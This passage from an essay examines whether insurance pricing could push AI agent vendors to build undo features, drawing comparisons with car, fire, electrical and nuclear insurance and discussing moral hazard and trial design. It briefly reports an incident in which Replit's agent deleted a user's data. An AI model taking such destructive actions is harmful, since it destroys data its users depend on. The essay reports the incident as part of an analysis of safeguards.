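| Monitored driving | Driver | Driver | Price, together with being watched |
| Fire and building-code scores | Property owner | Mostly local government | Requirements, with some pressure from price |
| Certified electrical equipment | Property owner | Manufacturer | Certification, then law |
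| Nuclear liability | Reactor operator | Reactor operator | Unclear, because several inspectors overlap |

The discount for Lojack comes closest to a discount for recoverability. Lojack is a hidden transmitter that greatly improves the chance of getting a stolen car back, and Ben-Shahar and Logue report in the Cato Institute article that insurers often take 20% off the premium for it. Part of Lojack's benefit comes from deterring thieves, which protects other owners too, but undo won't deter an agent from making mistakes. A car owner can also have Lojack fitted in any car, whereas the retailer may not be able to add undo to somebody else's software.

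The clearest measured change in behaviour comes from car insurers that monitor how people drive. A US study cited by Trout found that safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring in return for a possible discount, and that the drivers who accepted became 30% safer once monitored. The study separated this improvement from the drivers' earlier habits, which can't be done with cyber insurers' loss ratios. But a retailer would have to wait for its vendor to redesign the product, whereas a driver can slow down the same day.

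Fire insurance is harder to interpret. US insurers score fire departments, and they also use a schedule with more than 1,200 data points to score how well communities adopt and enforce building codes. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers give discounts for good scores because the schedules work. They cite a finding that adopting up-to-date codes saves $11 for every $1 spent. That figure measures the value of the codes, but a community might have adopted them without any discount.

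For individual buildings, a requirement for getting insurance seems to matter more than the price. CSIS says fire codes are enforced mainly because owners can't get fire insurance without complying. Price has more influence on whole communities, but homeowners pay the premiums while the local council runs the fire department and enforces the codes. Homeowners can at least vote the council out. The retailer can change vendors only if another vendor offers better undo and moving isn't too expensive.

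Safety standards can also change what manufacturers build, whatever their customers pay for insurance. In 1996 Underwriters Laboratories introduced a standard for a circuit breaker that detects dangerous electrical arcs, and the US electrical code began requiring the device in 1999. Manufacturers had to meet the standard to sell breakers for that use. Government engineers estimated that the device could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Trout and colleagues report that home fires involving electrical failures fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, although the totals don't show how much of the fall was due to the device.

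Nuclear insurance comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Inspectors from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) visit each plant and calculate an engineering rating that can add a surcharge to the premium. The company that runs the plant pays any surcharge. Large US reactors must carry $500 million of primary liability insurance, according to the American Nuclear Society. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes ANI as the only pool that writes this insurance, so a rival can't undercut the surcharge.

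Even here, nobody has shown that the premium differences of up to about 40% made reactors safer. Trout reports that ANI's ratings agree with NRC reports and with an industry body's safety index, which is good evidence that an insurer can measure safety. But the agreement also means that two other inspectors were already putting pressure on operators. ANI's visits supplement theirs, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety*. Operators also have a strong commercial reason to avoid accidents. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses nearly $1 million in sales for each day it is shut.

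Ordinary agents are unlikely to get a similar system. Trout recommends compulsory insurance and a single specialised insurer for a few leading AI developers, but only to cover catastrophes. Such a policy would not affect whether a customer-service agent keeps old addresses.

### How the price could reach the developer

The retailer buys the policy, but its vendor decides whether the agent saves the old value before overwriting a record. Ben-Shahar and Logue describe a similar problem with consumer products. A health insurer pays when a power tool injures one of its customers, but it doesn't know which tools they own and charges them all the same premium. The toolmaker's liability insurer asks about design, inspections and quality control. Ben-Shahar and Logue conclude that the manufacturer's insurer is much better placed to improve the product.

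For agents, that points to the vendor's own liability policy. Insurers also tend to give large policies more attention. Trout reports that big corporate customers get safety audits and tailored advice, while small ones get standard cover. One inspection of a vendor could improve an agent that thousands of retailers use. Munich Re already insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself.

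Vendors disclaim most of the losses that undo would reduce. If Cognition owes nothing for a customer's lost data, its liability insurer owes nothing either and has little reason to ask about restoration. The insurer would have more reason to ask if the vendor agreed to pay for failed restorations. Under the illustrative contract clause, more reliable restorations saved the vendor about $4,900 a year for each customer. The vendor would be the party able to make that improvement, and with 500 such customers it would save about $2.4 million a year.

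Procurement can also encourage developers to build agents that can be undone. CSIS notes that businesses routinely refuse to work with suppliers that can't prove they have insurance. But a certificate of insurance shows only that the vendor has cover, and the policy may have no terms on restoring data. A retailer would learn more from the vendor's latest restore results, and could make them a condition of the contract. One small retailer has little influence over a large vendor, but an insurer with thousands of customers could publish a list of agents that qualify for the discount. Vendors would then have a reason to get onto the list even if no customer asked them to.

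Certification could have the same effect if AIUC-1 covered recovery. Adding a restore test would probably affect more vendors than a discount in one insurer's policy, because the certificate also helps them sell.

### How the incentive could backfire

A discount for reversible actions gives vendors a reason to describe more actions as reversible. A vendor could rename its delete command "archive" and erase the archive an hour later. Under Chen's rules, where small payments carry no charge, an agent could split a $300 refund into three payments of $100 unless the contract also capped the total. An insurer can prevent some of this by choosing a sample of past actions itself and asking the vendor to reverse them.

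Hiding losses would be harder to detect. Trout warns that liability insurers can reduce claims either by preventing harm or by helping customers avoid legal responsibility for it, and he cites research suggesting that some cyber insurers have done the latter. The retailer's claims would fall if it stopped looking for misdirected emails, even if just as many customers' details still reached strangers.

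Businesses might also avoid irreversible work that is worth doing. Suppose the retailer's agent sends 4,000 emails a year, and one goes to the wrong person at a cost of $40,000. The expected harm is $10 per email. If the insurer charged $55 for each, as in Chen's hypothetical example, the retailer would stop using the agent for any email worth less than $55, including many worth several times the expected harm. An employee might send those emails instead, but employees also choose wrong addresses, so the insurer should compare the agent's risk with that of whoever would replace it.

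The most likely problem is that people check less carefully because they can undo mistakes. With undo, the retailer's errors cost an average of $12,640 each, compared with $40,000 without it. Harmful errors would have to rise from 5 to about 16 a year to bring total losses back to $200,000. If the retailer also counts the $30,000 it pays to run the system, undo stops being worthwhile at about 13 errors a year.

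At 16 errors, the number that can't be undone would have risen from one misdirected email a year to about three, and these alone would cost around $128,000. The retailer's total losses would be about the same as before it installed undo, but the people whose details leaked would be worse off. The insurer would start losing money well before that point. At 16 errors, it would expect to pay about $157,000 in claims against a premium of $75,000.

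Checking less can sometimes save money overall. If the retailer relaxed its checks only on changes to records, errors in those changes could rise from 4 to about 28 a year before total losses returned to $200,000. Suppose checking record changes costs $30,000 a year, and stopping would add four errors. The extra losses would be $23,200, so the retailer and its insurer together would save $6,800. But the insurer would pay $14,000 of those losses until it raised the premium, so the retailer would be tempted to stop checking even where the extra errors cost more than the checks.

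An insurer could respond by requiring a person to approve actions that can't be undone and letting the customer decide about the rest. It could also adjust each year's premium for the number of errors in the agent's logs, including those the retailer reversed, but counting reversed errors gives the retailer a reason not to record them.

### Other reasons to build undo

Developers were building undo long before any insurer considered a discount for it. Programmers use version control because it lets them experiment, and agents such as STRATUS use undo for the same reason. Undo improves the product every day, so developers benefit from it more often than they would from an annual insurance discount. However, the undo they build for this reason mostly covers systems they control, and a coding agent, for example, gains little from being able to recall an email.

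Customers can also force changes after a failure. Replit separated test databases from live ones after its agent deleted Lemkin's data, and Railway extended its 48-hour deletion window after the PocketOS incident. Both companies faced bad publicity, and no insurer then published a price for undo. Customer demand is weaker before an incident, when buyers can't easily compare backups they hope never to need. In economic models reviewed by Trout, manufacturers generally take too little care when buyers can't see how safe a product is. Reputation can make up for some of this, but it works less well when many firms compete.

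Where a company is liable only for negligence, courts in practice compare its conduct with what is normal in the industry. Trout argues that an insurer then has reason to bring customers up to the usual standard but not to raise it. If most vendors offered no way to undo an agent's actions, a vendor without one might not look negligent. The EU's new product liability rules avoid this problem for defective consumer agents, because liability under them doesn't depend on carelessness.

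Regulators can require an undo window. UK law already lets banks delay suspicious payments, and a stricter rule could make hosting companies keep deleted databases for a week. Such a rule would cover every company at once, including uninsured ones, but it would also apply where the cost exceeded the benefit. CSIS doubts that legislation can keep up with the technology. It argues that US cybersecurity laws covered only narrow areas for decades while insurers' requirements shaped what companies did, although other researchers doubt that those requirements stopped many breaches.

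Insurance prices that reward recoverability barely exist, so they can't explain the undo features agents have today. They would probably matter most for safeguards that cost money, protect people outside the business and do little for everyday performance. A ten-minute hold on outgoing email is an example. Developers gain almost nothing from it and customers find it annoying, but it prevents a loss that no backup can repair.

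### How to tell which one worked

If insurers begin to offer discounts and agents become easier to undo, the discounts may not be the cause. An insurer could test this by randomly varying the discount, where regulators allow it. It might offer half of its renewing customers 10% off for passing a restore drill and the other half 30%. If 20% of the first group and 30% of the second passed, about 290 customers in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a fall in claims would take far more customers, because far fewer will have a serious loss in a year than will install undo.

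The trial should record what customers changed as well as who passed. A retailer that already had a good backup could pass without changing anything. The discount would then have attracted a good customer without improving its ability to undo an agent's actions. Testing every customer before announcing the discount would separate the two effects, much as the driving study did.

Restore times could help separate the effect of price from that of an entry requirement. If an insurer requires restoration within four hours and most customers settle just under four, they are responding to the requirement. If customers with a discount that grows as restore times fall keep improving to two hours and then one, price is probably contributing.

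Randomised trials of vendors are less practical because a few large companies supply many of the agents. Researchers could compare the dates on which vendors added undo with the dates of incidents, legal changes and new insurance discounts. The EU's liability rules protect only individuals, so if vendors lengthen undo windows first in consumer products sold in Europe, the law is the more likely cause. If longer windows appear first in business products whose buyers qualify for a discount, and no well-known failure came just before, insurance is a more plausible explanation.
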